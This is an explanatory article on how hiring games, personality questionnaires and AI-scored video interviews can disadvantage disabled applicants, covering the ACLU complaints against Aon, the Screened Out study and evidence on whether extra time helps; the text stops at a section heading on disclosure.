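Employers can score applicants' behaviour without using a camera or microphone. Hiring games record what a player clicks and how quickly, and personality questionnaires record which statements an applicant agrees with. These tests avoid errors in analysing faces and speech, but a disability can still lower an applicant's score.

### How a game measures traits

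Many hiring games are versions of tasks that psychologists use in the laboratory. *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) describes two that simulate games from Pymetrics, which another vendor, Harver, bought in 2022. In the balloon game, the player clicks a button to inflate 15 balloons and tries to collect each one before it bursts. Each balloon bursts after a random number of clicks, and the player earns nothing for a burst balloon. In the attention game, seven objects appear in a row, each facing left or right, and the player must indicate which way the middle one faces. The player does this 85 times in quick succession.

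The software turns the clicks into features. For the balloon game, an obvious measure of risk-taking is the average number of clicks on the balloons the player collected. For the attention game, the software can count errors and calculate how much the outer objects distract the player:

distraction = average time when the outer objects face the other way − average time when they face the same way

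If these times are 650 and 570 milliseconds, the distraction score is 80 milliseconds. The vendor then combines such features into trait scores. The balloon game supposedly measures risk-taking, decision-making and sociability, though its connection to sociability is not obvious.

To apply the results to a particular job, a vendor can have the employer's successful staff play the same games and fit a model that separates them from other players, much like the interview models built on past hires. Suppose good salespeople average 40 clicks per balloon and other players average 30. The model gives extra clicks a positive weight, so an applicant who averages 20 loses points, even if nobody has checked that selling requires taking risks.

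A disability can change these features without changing the trait. A hand tremor might add 200 milliseconds to each of an applicant's responses. This lowers their score if the software measures average speed, but the delay cancels out in the distraction score, which stays at 80 milliseconds. If the tremor instead makes every response a third slower, the distraction score rises to 107 milliseconds, and the applicant looks more distractible than they are.

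Blind players have a bigger problem. One participant in the study by Luria and colleagues could play the balloon game only by using a screen reader, which normally reads text aloud, to recognise the text in the image and simulate mouse clicks. A player who has to do this for every click may well stop earlier, and the assessment software would record that as caution. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) makes a similar point about hiring tests that score completion time, since navigating a website may take longer with a screen reader.

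Other games test a skill that a disability directly affects. In an emotion recognition game in the same study, players had three minutes to match each of 40 photographs of people to one of eight emotions. The ACLU's October 2026 complaint about Criteria Corporation focuses on a similar product, Emotify, which asks applicants to interpret facial expressions. The ACLU says Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism. An autistic participant told Luria's team that many autistic people use the social context to work out how someone feels, and a photograph leaves that out. A low score may therefore be a poor measure of how well an applicant understands colleagues.

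### How a questionnaire measures traits

The personality questionnaire in *Screened Out* has 90 statements about work, such as "I enjoy working with others". Suppose the answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The software reverses the answers to statements where agreement indicates a low level of a trait, so a 4 for "I avoid parties" becomes 6 − 4 = 2 for extraversion. It then averages the answers for each trait and standardises the result against a reference group. If the group's average is 3.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, an applicant who averages 3.2 scores −1, lower than about 84% of the group. An employer can set a minimum score or, as with the games, compare the applicant's traits with those of successful employees.

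Aon, a large consulting firm, sells a more elaborate questionnaire called ADEPT-15, which measures 15 traits. According to the ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), applicants see two statements at a time, choose the one they agree with more and say how strongly they agree. They can't agree with both or skip a pair. Aon generally pairs statements that sound about equally desirable, which makes it harder to fake a good result. After each answer, the software updates its estimate of the applicant's traits and uses it to choose the next pair from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. The employer can receive a score for each trait and an overall score for how well the applicant fits the job.

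### The complaint about Aon's tests

The ACLU filed its complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, on 30 May 2024. It accused Aon of misleading employers by advertising its tests as "bias-free". The complaint compares statements from ADEPT-15 with statements from the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire that clinicians commonly use as one part of an autism assessment:

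| ADEPT-15 | Autism Spectrum Quotient |
|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" | Finding it easy to tell from a face what someone thinks or feels |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | "I find social situations easy" |
| "I enjoy talking to people" | "I enjoy social chit chat" |
| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | "New situations make me anxious" |

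The overlap is clear, but it does not by itself show that autistic applicants get lower scores. The ACLU had access to only a few of the statements, and the first two in the table come from its client's memory of the test. Almost any personality questionnaire would also include a question about whether people enjoy company.

Research on the traits themselves is better evidence. Ten of the 15 traits are based on the Big Five. The complaint cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Jennifer Lodi-Smith and colleagues, which found that autism was associated with lower emotional stability, extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. A 2010 meta-analysis by Roman Kotov and colleagues found that people with depression or anxiety tended to score low on emotional stability and conscientiousness.

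Aon defines Positivity as the extent to which someone is "happy, optimistic, and resilient", and Composure as the extent to which they are "composed, calm, and relaxed". An applicant with depression who honestly reports feeling unhappy will therefore tend to score lower on Positivity, and one with an anxiety disorder who reports worrying will tend to score lower on Composure.

Such a score may be accurate, unlike a transcript full of misheard words. If it is, the main disagreement is about whether the job requires the trait. Composure plausibly matters for someone who answers calls from angry customers, but a person who worries a lot at home may still be calm on the phone. Many of the known ADEPT-15 statements don't mention work, so they can't distinguish worry at home from worry at work. Aon nevertheless markets the test for all roles and levels.

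Aon said it had designed ADEPT-15 to have minimal differences by disability status. In 166 pages of technical documentation, the ACLU found only one step towards this. Outside lawyers reviewed the questionnaire's statements, and Aon reworded or removed those that raised legal concerns, such as those referring to seeing, speaking or hearing. The ACLU found no sign that experts on autism or mental health had reviewed the statements.

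In one case study, Aon reported that candidates who disclosed a disability passed its assessments at a similar rate to candidates who did not disclose one. But as with bias audits, a single pass rate for all disabilities can hide the exclusion of people with particular disabilities. There appear to be no public figures on how autistic people or people with depression score on ADEPT-15.

Aon's own figures also cast doubt on the reliability of ADEPT-15. When people took the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was below .70 for ten of the 15 traits. The lowest was .44, for Awareness, which is Aon's version of emotional intelligence and one of the traits that the ACLU links most closely to autism. At that reliability, the standard deviation of the random error is about three-quarters that of the scores themselves. Employers should therefore give little weight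 to any applicant's Awareness score.

The ACLU makes a weaker objection to the way the test adapts, arguing that people with very high or low trait levels will see more extreme statements and may therefore get more extreme scores. But matching statements to a person's estimated level normally makes the estimate more precise without pushing it up or down.

The complaint also covers vidAssess-AI, which scores recorded interviews using the ADEPT-15 traits, and gridChallenge, a memory game. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) reports that Aon found racial differences in gridChallenge scores but that it is unknown whether Aon or its customers have analysed the game's effect on disabled applicants.

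### Aon's reply and the cases since

An Aon spokesperson told Legal Dive that the tools are intended to be fair to everyone and follow "industry best practices" and EEOC, legal and professional guidelines. The spokesperson added that clients use them alongside other screenings and reviews. If so, a low score may do less harm than if it automatically ruled an applicant out, but this does not address the ACLU's point about the overlap with autism questionnaires.

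In June 2024, *Advocates Say Workplace AI Vendors 'Ignore' Disability Bias* (Cullen, 2024) reported that both the FTC and the EEOC were investigating. The FTC appears to have made no public decision as of early December 2026. Olga Akselrod, the ACLU lawyer who filed the complaints, later told The Daily Dot that she was not optimistic about strict enforcement by the current federal administration.

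The EEOC dismissed a charge by Dustin Jones, an autistic applicant whose account matches the ACLU client's, and told him he could sue. On 3 December 2025 he filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Illinois against Aon and MarketStar, a company that runs outsourced sales teams. According to his *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Jones applied to MarketStar for a sales engineer job in February 2023 and took ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge six days later. He alleges that MarketStar converted personality results into match scores from 1 to 100 and automatically rejected applicants below a cut-off.

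Jones also had interviews with a recruiter, a sales director and two sales engineers. He says the interviews went well, but he heard nothing after 27 February. They probably came after the tests. If so, his scores did not eliminate him at the first stage, and his case depends partly on whether the scores affected the final decision. There appears to be no ruling yet.

### Why extra time cannot help with an untimed questionnaire

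Extra time cannot help applicants with an untimed personality questionnaire, because there is no deadline to extend. An applicant who avoids large groups will give the same honest answer after ten seconds or ten minutes, and the software will score it the same way.

If a questionnaire has a time limit, extending it could help an applicant with dyslexia who would otherwise not finish, but it would not help an applicant with depression who finished comfortably and scored low on Positivity.

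An applicant could use the extra time to work out which answers the employer wants, but an accommodation that works only if the applicant answers less honestly is a poor one. Aon's paired statements are also meant to prevent applicants from tailoring their answers.

Applicants can also misunderstand a statement. The ACLU cites research suggesting that autistic people are more likely to take test questions literally. Someone who does may be unable to respond to "I prefer to do things with others" without knowing which things and which people. They need an explanation or a more specific question, and extra time alone may not help.

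### The "Screened Out" study

*Screened Out* describes disabled people's experiences with both kinds of test. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, published it in November 2024 with Coworker.org and the American Association of People with Disabilities. The 17 participants were aged 18 to 59. Eleven had or were likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. The most common disabilities were cognitive disabilities, vision disabilities and difficulty walking.

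Between November 2023 and May 2024, participants tried up to eight simulated hiring tests on two test preparation websites, in two sessions of up to two hours each. A researcher then interviewed each participant for an hour. The tests included the personality questionnaire and games described above, an arithmetic game, a situational judgement test and a recorded interview in which software classified participants' facial expressions. The lawyers also took a reasoning test.

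Nine of the 17 could not complete at least one test because of their disability. Another seven scored below the fifth percentile on at least one.

| Test | Results |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic game | 7 of 17 could not complete it, and 9 scored below the fifth percentile |
| Attention game | Only 1 of 7 participants with vision disabilities completed it |
| Emotion recognition game | 2 of 17 could not complete it, and the other 15 had an average accuracy of 31.2 out of 100 |
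| Situational judgement test | Of 7 participants with cognitive disabilities, 1 could not complete it, 4 scored in the bottom quarter, and 2 scored in the 67th and 72nd percentiles |
| Recorded interview | The software classified 1 of 14 participants as "happy" in any answer; 40% of all classifications were "neutral" and 18% "angry" |

The arithmetic game shows how a game can measure more than its makers intend. Four bubbles containing sums appear on different parts of the screen, and the player has to pop those that match a target number before they disappear. A player who is good at arithmetic can fail because they can't see the bubbles, switch attention between them or move the pointer quickly. A written list of sums would test arithmetic with fewer of these obstacles.

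Nine of the ten participants who completed this game scored below the fifth percentile. On average, fewer than one person in a typical group of ten would score that low. But if the percentiles compare participants with other users of the websites, many of whom will have practised, lack of practice may explain part of the gap.

Most blind and low-vision participants said their screen readers could not interpret the tests. Several people with cognitive disabilities found the screens too crowded. A lawyer with a brain injury scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games, despite taking depositions and arguing motions in court. Most participants also thought it would be hard to get through the tests without revealing their disability.

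Some participants wanted accessible versions of the tests, while others thought that some tests would discriminate however well they were designed. A few liked being able to prepare and record interview answers at home. Participants broadly agreed that employers should use the tests only alongside human review and never to screen people out.

With only 17 participants, the study can't show how common these problems are, and CDT did not intend it to represent disabled people in general. It had no non-disabled comparison group, and the software might have classified non-disabled people's faces as "neutral" or "angry" just as often. The tests may also differ from the versions employers buy, and CDT did not know how employers use the scores. The study is more useful for identifying specific barriers, such as games that don't work with a screen reader.

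*Disqualified by Disability* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mix of 17 participants and the same main results, so the two are best treated as one study. The later paper also discusses the history of personality tests, which employers used in the early 20th century to screen out workers they considered "maladjusted".

One of the two test preparation websites let participants request 25% more time, and the other offered no accommodations. More time might have helped someone who read the questions slowly, but it would not have made the games work with a screen reader.

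## What extra time changes and what it leaves

Many disabled applicants lose points because of both time pressure and differences in how they look, sound or behave. Extra time mainly addresses the first problem, so it can help them considerably but still leave them far behind equally capable applicants.

### Preparation time, answering time and retakes

In a recorded interview, "extra time" can mean longer to prepare, longer to answer or another attempt. The standard limits can be tight. ERE's *A Guide to Making a First Impression With Candidates* (2021) describes how a university hired student staff for its welcome week. Applicants had 30 seconds to prepare for each question and two minutes to answer. The university did not allow retakes, in order to put every applicant on an equal footing.

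Longer preparation helps people who need more time to read a question, understand it or plan an answer. Someone with dyslexia might spend most of those 30 seconds reading. A blind applicant has to find the question on the page with a screen reader, listen to it and then find the record button. How long this takes depends on the page. *Measuring justice in machine learning* notes that screen-reader users can get through text much faster than sighted readers, though they may navigate a website more slowly.

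Experiments have had mixed results on whether preparation time improves answers. Basch, Brenner and colleagues (2021), in *A good thing takes time*, found that people who had time to prepare got better ratings, apparently because they used it to plan what to say. But Orji (2025), in *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees’ experience*, found no effect on performance. Both experiments were about applicants in general, and the benefit could well be larger for people who read slowly.

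Extra time helps people who speak or type slowly. In HireVue's training data, applicants generally had three minutes per answer and used about one minute and 45 seconds. An applicant with dysarthria who speaks at half the usual rate would need three and a half minutes to say the same thing, so a three-minute limit would cut off the end of the answer. A 25% extension would give them three minutes and 45 seconds, which is enough. The longer answer would also raise their score in any model that gives credit for length. Someone who types with one finger would benefit similarly in a written interview.

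A retake lets an applicant replace a recording that went badly. This can help someone who stammers more on some attempts than on others, or whose tics interrupted the first recording, but not someone with a difference that appears in every recording, such as facial palsy. Orji points out that the option to re-record may give some people a sense of control but lead others to keep trying for a perfect answer.

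### When a time limit affects the score

Psychologists call a test speeded if scores depend partly on how fast people work, and a power test if nearly everyone has enough time to do their best. The same time limit can be generous for most people but too short for a few.

*Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), a review for the English exams regulator Ofqual, concludes that extra time works well when other people are already doing about as well as they can within the standard limit, because the extra minutes then only remove a disadvantage. If the limit is too tight for everyone, people without extra time have a reasonable complaint, and it would be better to relax the limit for all.

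A time limit makes sense if the job itself requires speed. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* that written medical exams should give everyone as much time as they need, because these exams are supposed to measure knowledge and reasoning. But they would keep time limits in simulations where time matters, such as responding to a cardiac arrest. An employer could reasonably time a test for emergency call handlers, but it is hard to see why an answer about teamwork has to fit into one minute.

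Orji tested how much the time limit matters in recorded interviews by giving 185 people one, three or five minutes per question. People with one minute used almost all of it, so the limit probably constrained most of them. Those with three minutes spoke for longer and did best overall. Their ratings differed for clarity and relevance, but not for competence. People with five minutes spoke for about as long as those with three but performed worse.

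An employer with a one-minute limit could help most applicants by raising it to three minutes for everyone. Extending the limit beyond three minutes would mainly help people who speak slowly.

### Research on extended time in education

Most research on extra time comes from schools and universities. Much of it tests the "interaction hypothesis", which predicts that extra time will raise scores for students who need it but not for other students.

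Sireci, Li and Scarpati found in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* that extended time fairly consistently helped students with disabilities more than others, but the others often gained too. In one meta-analysis they describe, extended time raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations for students with disabilities and 0.30 for students without. In another review they describe, which covered five experiments, students with learning disabilities improved in 31 of 32 comparisons and other students improved in half. Most of these comparisons used a reading test on which speed appears to affect scores, which may explain why so many students gained.

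Sireci and colleagues also describe a large study of the SAT, a US college admissions test. Students with learning disabilities who took it in standard time and then with extended time gained about 45 points on the verbal test and 38 on maths. Students without disabilities who took it twice in standard time gained about 13 and 12 points. Subtracting this gain from retaking the test leaves roughly 32 and 26 points for the extra time. Another study estimated that 50% more time would give students without disabilities about 10 extra points on the verbal test and 20 on maths. The comparison is rough because the students were not randomly assigned, but it suggests that students with learning disabilities benefited much more on the verbal test and only slightly more on maths.

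Some students may also get more time than they need. SAT scores from tests with extended time tended to overpredict the first-year college grades of students with learning disabilities, though an older study did not find this for students with visual or physical disabilities. But scores can also overpredict later performance if students no longer get extra time. Medical students who had extra time on the admissions test later passed licensing exams at lower rates, but Weiner and colleagues point out that the researchers did not know whether these students still had extra time on the later exams.

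More recent reviews also report mixed results. Cuff and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, 32 of them from the United States. Most found some benefit, and disabled students gained more than other students more often than they gained less. The National Center on Educational Outcomes' *Extended Time* (2026) reviewed 26 studies and called the evidence inconclusive. Eleven found a positive effect, three mixed effects and twelve no significant effect.

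The results are mixed partly because extra time helps only students who would otherwise run out of time and who use the extra time well. Researchers at Teachers College, Columbia University found that only about 28% of disabled students who received extended time on a 2017 national maths test used any of it. Digital Promise's *Making Extended Time Work for All Students* (2025) reports that students with learning disabilities who worked methodically benefited most, while others lost interest however much time they had. Cuff and colleagues cite a study in which students with more symptoms of ADHD were less able to benefit.

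Getting used to extra time may also take practice, and a job applicant usually has only one attempt. *Undergraduate medical education for neurodivergent students* describes a study in which medical students with specific learning difficulties did better in regular tests after they received extra time, but the improvement could take up to a year to become significant.

This research leaves large gaps for employers. Cuff and colleagues note that it has concentrated on learning disabilities and that physical disabilities need more study. School tests also rarely score how a student looks or sounds, so the research shows how extra time can affect the content of an answer but provides almost no evidence on whether extra time corrects a score that also depends on presentation.

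### A worked example

Suppose a product scores interviews with this formula:

score = 0.7 × content + 0.3 × presentation

Among typical applicants, content and presentation are independent and follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the score is then

√(0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.762

and a cut-off of 1.28 × 0.762 ≈ 0.976 passes 10% of typical applicants.

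Now take a group of disabled applicants who would do the job equally well. Time pressure lowers their content scores by 0.5, and their condition lowers their presentation scores by 1.5. Their average score is

0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−1.5) = −0.80

The cut-off is now 0.976 + 0.80 = 1.776 above their average, or 2.33 standard deviations, and about 1.0% of them pass.

Suppose extra time removes the whole loss on content. The loss on presentation still lowers the average score by 0.45. The cut-off is then 1.87 standard deviations above the group's average, so 3.1% pass. Extra time triples their chances, but they are still less than a third as likely to pass as equally able applicants. An employer that only compared disabled applicants with and without extra time could easily conclude that the accommodation had solved the problem.

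The result is different for people who have only one of these difficulties:

| What lowers the score | Pass rate in standard time | Pass rate with extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure only | 4.1% | 10% |
| Presentation only | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Both | 1.0% | 3.1% |

If an applicant with dyslexia is in the first row, extra time is the right accommodation. Someone with facial palsy who reads and speaks at the usual speed may be in the second row and gain nothing from extra time.

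Extra time could bring the third group up to 10% only if it raised their content scores above their true level. To offset the loss of 0.45 from presentation, content would have to be overstated by

0.45 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.64

The average member of the group would then need a higher content score than about 74% of typical applicants, despite being no more able. Extra time is unlikely to raise scores that much, because an applicant who has already given a complete answer has little to add. Even if it did, applicants whose condition hardly affected their presentation would get too much credit, and those it affected most would still get too little.

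### How much weight presentation can have

Extra time comes closer to being enough as the weight of presentation falls. In the next table, the weights always add up to 1, the cut-off always passes 10% of typical applicants, and the disabled group has the same losses as before.

| Weight of presentation | Pass rate in standard time | Pass rate with extra time | Content overstatement needed for 10% |
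|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.1% | 8.7% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 7.4% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.50 |

Even if presentation has a weight of only 0.1, extra time still leaves the group's pass rate about a quarter below that of typical applicants. For the group's pass rate to reach 8%, the minimum under the four-fifths rule, presentation can have a weight of no more than about 0.075. Brookings cited a far higher weight, 29%, for facial movements in HireVue's 2019 scores.

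Extra time may not be enough even when the weight is 0. The first row assumes that time pressure causes the whole loss on content. If speech recognition errors caused the same loss instead, the pass rate would stay at 3.7% however long the applicant had, because the software would also mistranscribe the longer answer. Applicants might reduce these errors by using the extra time to speak more slowly and clearly, but they would then be compensating for the software's weakness.

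The sizes of the losses are invented and would differ between applicants. The example also leaves out the pull towards the average, which can lower pass rates further. But whatever the exact numbers, an accommodation that restores only content will leave part of the gap as long as presentation counts and a disability lowers the score for it.

### How extra time could affect presentation

The example assumes that extra time leaves presentation as it was. In practice it could improve it. An applicant who feels less rushed may stammer less or look more relaxed. The change in the score would be

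change in score = 0.7 × change in content + 0.3 × change in presentation

so any improvement in presentation would add to the benefit.

The evidence for such an improvement is weak. Basch and colleagues found that planning the answer explained why preparation time improved interview ratings, and that reduced strain did not. In Orji's experiment, the time limit did not affect how anxious people were overall. Neither result rules out a benefit for disabled applicants, who may feel time pressure more strongly. The National Center on Educational Outcomes also reports that most students reacted positively to extra time, with greater confidence or motivation. But even if extra time relaxes an applicant with Parkinson's disease, their face may still move very little.

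Extra time could also lower presentation scores. Suppose an applicant gives a 200-word answer in 100 seconds, which is 120 words per minute. With more time, they pause to think and take 130 seconds to say the same 200 words. Their measured speaking rate falls to 92 words per minute, although the answer is just as good. A model that rewards fluency or quick responses would give them a lower score because they used the accommodation.

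In the worked example, if longer pauses lowered presentation by another 0.5, only 1.9% of the disabled group would pass with extra time instead of 3.1%. That is still more than the 1.0% who pass without it. The benefit would disappear only if presentation fell by another 1.2 or so, which would be a large change.

Human raters may also mark down answers that go on too long. Orji analysed recorded interviews with 114 people and found that about 80% kept talking at least once after signalling that their answer was finished. The added parts contained more pauses. Raters who watched the full answers gave lower marks for performance and persuasiveness than raters who watched only the first part. The pauses may not have caused the lower marks, since the added parts also had different content. But a model trained on such ratings could learn to penalise long endings, and a longer time limit gives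 applicants more time to add them.

Extra preparation time carries less of this risk, because the applicant does most of the thinking before the recording starts. It is therefore usually a better choice than extra answering time for someone who needs time to plan. Someone who speaks slowly needs extra answering time, and the vendor would also have to remove speaking rate and pauses from the score to avoid penalising them. A longer overall limit may not help in games that score response speed, because the software still records each slow response.

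### Autistic adults who had plenty of time

*Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers* (2020), by Katie Maras and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment on what extra time does not change. They asked 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults in Britain seven ordinary interview questions each. The two groups had similar average ages and IQ scores. If someone could not think of an answer, the interviewer gave them plenty of time before moving on, and repeated or rephrased the question on request.

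Four employment professionals then read the transcripts without knowing who was autistic and rated each answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The autistic group averaged 3.41 and the non-autistic group 3.91, a large difference of about one standard deviation (1.03).

The researchers used comments from the professionals and the participants to improve the questions. The professionals most often wanted better examples and more specific detail. Autistic participants asked for more specific questions in 20 comments, for visual supports such as a printout in 21, and for more time to prepare or respond in only six. These counts don't show how many people held each view, but they suggest participants considered time a smaller problem than the questions themselves.

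One original question was "What experience do you have of managing high workloads?" The new version asked applicants to think of an occasion when they had many tasks and little time, then describe the situation, what strategies they used and whether these worked. Applicants no longer had to guess that the interviewer wanted an example with a result.

About six months later, 21 people from each group came back for a second interview with the new type of question. They also had a printout, answered one part of each question at a time and knew how many questions to expect. The professionals rated both groups' answers higher than before, and the autistic group improved more (p = .031 for the difference in improvement). Among people who did both interviews, the gap between the groups shrank by about a quarter, from 0.85 to 0.62 standard deviations.

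The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = .055), but the sample was too small to show that it had closed. The professionals' overall impressions of the autistic group also remained less favourable, and did not improve significantly more than their impressions of the other group.

The experiment has several weaknesses besides its size. Everyone answered the standard questions first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Practice alone would explain the narrowing gap only if it helped autistic people more, which is possible because they had less work experience and perhaps less experience of interviews. The researchers asked different questions the second time, which reduces but does not remove this problem. They also changed the wording, the printout and the way of asking at the same time, so the results can't show which change helped most.

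The researchers also did not compare ample time with a strict limit, and autistic participants might have done even worse under time pressure. The professionals often suggested that participants should think before answering or focus on the question, and longer preparation might help with that. Participants suggested getting the questions in advance, which the researchers did not test. The experiment therefore shows that ample time was not enough to close the gap, though extra time may still help.

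Because the professionals read transcripts, the results cover the content of the answers and the form of the questions, not how software scores a face or voice on camera. Even with a transcript-only product, extra time would probably not make up for vague questions. Format was also at issue in the British Brookes case, in which an autistic applicant challenged a multiple-choice test.

### More of the same test

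An employer can easily record that a disabled applicant received 50% more time, but it is harder to find out whether the applicant could use that time to show what they can do. Alan Lundgard's *Measuring justice in machine learning* illustrates the difference with a hypothetical hiring platform that tries to be fair by sending more application tests to people from groups that have faced discrimination. If the tests don't work with a screen reader, a blind applicant gains nothing from receiving more of them.

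Lundgard bases this argument on a debate in political philosophy. John Rawls proposed judging a society's justice partly by how it distributes resources such as income and opportunities. Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same resources, and that a measure of justice should account for this. Lundgard applies Sen's objection to software that distributes opportunities according to a simple count.

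Extra time is easy to measure, and it can help applicants who read or speak slowly give better answers. But it does not make an inaccessible test a fair measure of what applicants can do.

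## Asking for an accommodation

Extra time is usually the easiest accommodation to request. To get a different one, an applicant has to find out that software will score them, learn what it scores, decide whether to reveal a disability and persuade the employer to agree. The employer or vendor then has to make the change before the assessment.

Suppose each of these five steps works for 80% of the applicants who reach it. The share who end up with the accommodation they need is

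0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about a third. If a button grants extra time automatically, applicants who need only that don't have to learn what the software scores or persuade anyone. Three steps remain, and 0.8³ ≈ 51% succeed. The 80% is invented, but a request process can clearly fail most applicants even if no single step looks bad.

### Finding out that software will score the answers

Some applicants don't know whether they have taken an automated assessment. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), surveyed 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. Of those surveyed, 42% said an employer had required them to take an automated interview or test, and another 14% were unsure. These shares did not differ between disabled and non-disabled respondents.

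People in these two groups then each described one recent assessment, which 64% of the disabled candidates and 59% of the others thought had probably or definitely used AI. They could only guess, and many may have taken a simple multiple-choice test. When candidates listed every type of automated assessment they had been required to take, 162 named such a test and 96 named a video interview in which a computer asked the questions. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 72% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

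This step should usually work with HireVue's AI-scored assessments. Applicants first see a consent statement that explains where and why the company uses AI, how the AI evaluates answers, and that opting out will not exclude them from the hiring process. But an applicant who first learns about the scoring from the opening screens may have little time left to contact the employer. Some laws also require notice.

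### Finding out what it scores

An applicant who doesn't know that software scores eye contact or tone of voice can't ask the employer to ignore those traits. A notice that mentions only "AI" doesn't tell someone with facial palsy whether their face will affect the result. Because products differ, applicants can also ask for the wrong thing. Asking HireVue to ignore a still face would achieve nothing, because HireVue doesn't score faces. A deaf applicant might not think to ask who will check the transcript.

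Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, studied how disabled people in the United States view AI-scored video interviews. They spoke to 19 people aged 21 to 54, 11 of them in five focus groups and eight in individual interviews. Nine had taken an interview of this kind. The researchers grouped the participants' concerns into four themes:

| Theme | Example from a participant |
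|---|---|
| The software favours people who look and sound non-disabled | One expected to lose points for "autistic traits" such as tone of voice and little eye contact |
| The employer learns about the applicant, who learns little in return | A woman with cerebral palsy normally watches whether interviewers offer her the lift as well as the stairs |
| Applicants lose control over how they present themselves | A blind woman who prefers not to disclose feared that software would detect her disability |
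| The software intrudes on privacy | One compared the interviews to facial recognition without consent |

Participants who had taken such interviews said they couldn't tell what counted as a good answer. One sometimes has severe "brain fog" and relies on asking the interviewer to clarify questions. A recorded interview has no interviewer to ask, so an applicant may not realize they need help until a confusing question appears.

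Time also mattered to some participants. A woman with dyslexia described an accessible interview with a human interviewer in which she had the questions in advance, five minutes between questions and breaks if she needed them. Extra preparation time would provide part of this, but five minutes with an unfamiliar question is very different from several days to prepare.

The study is too small to show how common these views are. Participants came partly through personal contacts and referrals, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to take part. The researchers report that none of the participants who had taken AI-scored interviews had succeeded in them, but this doesn't show that the software was responsible.

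### What the researchers told participants

During each session, Kameswaran and colleagues showed a HireVue marketing video, then explained how software measures faces and voices and uses the measurements to infer qualities such as excitement. They based the explanation on academic papers from 2015 and 2016. One sample question described HireVue as analysing facial expressions and vocal cues.

HireVue's AI now scores interviews using only the transcript, so that description of them is out of date. Participants' objections to facial scoring therefore apply better to products such as Interviewer.AI's. Their objections to speaking to a camera without being able to ask anyone questions apply to almost any recorded interview.

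The paper also states that platforms like HireVue have features that automatically detect disability, and suggests they probably do so by flagging unusual facial expressions or speech. Its only source for the first claim is a 2018 HireVue patent application. Justia's *Patents Assigned to HireVue* includes the abstract of the resulting patent, granted in 2022. The patented method uses interview data to identify a group of disabled people, finds the characteristics that distinguish their interviews and applies them to the data of someone without the disability. It then calculates how that person's job performance score changes.

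The paper's concern has some basis, since the method's first step identifies disabled people. But the method is meant to measure how features linked to a disability affect scores, and disabled applicants need vendors to run this kind of test. A patent also doesn't show that a company uses the method in a product. HireVue says it collects recordings, transcripts, game data and profile information, but no protected health information. This doesn't rule out inferring disability from a recording, but there appears to be no public evidence that HireVue does so.

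Participants' fear of automatic detection still matters because it could discourage people from applying or asking for help. If even researchers struggle to work out what a product measures, an applicant with a few days to complete an interview is unlikely to do better.

### Choosing from a short menu

HireVue's extra-time button is for applicants who need more time "due to a qualified disability", while all other requests go to the employer. An applicant who is unsure what to ask for may well choose the button, because it is quick and makes extra time look like a request employers expect. There appears to be no published research on how much providing a button for only one accommodation changes what people ask for.

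HireVue recommends that a person work out what each applicant needs. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told SW Londoner that the variety in how disability appears is a challenge for every method of evaluating candidates. That is a sensible reason not to automate everything, but a menu could still list a few other common options, such as written questions or a human rater, alongside extra time.

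The AFB survey suggests that lack of time is only part of the problem. Shock and Silverman found that 10% of disabled candidates (14 people) did not have enough time to finish their assessment, compared with 5% of non-disabled candidates (three people). "Other trouble" affected 15% of disabled candidates (21 people) and 5% of non-disabled candidates (three people). These numbers are small, and the gap for time in particular could easily be due to chance. An autistic candidate said the questions seemed designed to exclude anyone who wasn't neurotypical.

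Davies, Heasman and colleagues (2023), in *Access to employment*, asked people in Britain which hiring methods worked for them. Between March 2019 and April 2020 they surveyed 225 autistic adults, 64 with other conditions such as anxiety, depression or dyslexia (the "neurodivergent" group), and 88 with none of these (the "neurotypical" group). Participants rated each method they had experienced from 1 (very negative) to 4 (very positive):

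| Method | Autistic | Other neurodivergent | Neurotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 2.21 | 2.75 | 3.13 |
| Group task | 1.60 | 2.53 | 2.67 |
| Psychometric test | 2.13 | 2.29 | 2.96 |
| Online test | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.77 |
| Work trial | 2.60 | 2.67 | 3.19 |

Autistic participants rated interviews, group tasks and psychometric tests significantly lower than neurotypical participants did, but the differences for online tests and work trials were not significant. All three groups wanted more practical methods that let them show relevant skills, and autistic participants wanted less ambiguous questions. Extra time in the same interview would not make the method more practical or the questions less ambiguous.

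The survey did not cover recorded video interviews separately. One autistic participant preferred remote interviews because they could take their time "without appearing hesitant", an advantage that might disappear if software measured pauses. Another called a Skype interview the worst thing imaginable. Participants were mostly well educated, and more than two-thirds of the autistic group had paid work, so the survey probably under-represented the people whom hiring processes exclude most often.

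Some participants suggested that employers publish a list of available adjustments. For an automated assessment, the list would be more useful if it also covered what the software scores.

### Deciding whether to disclose

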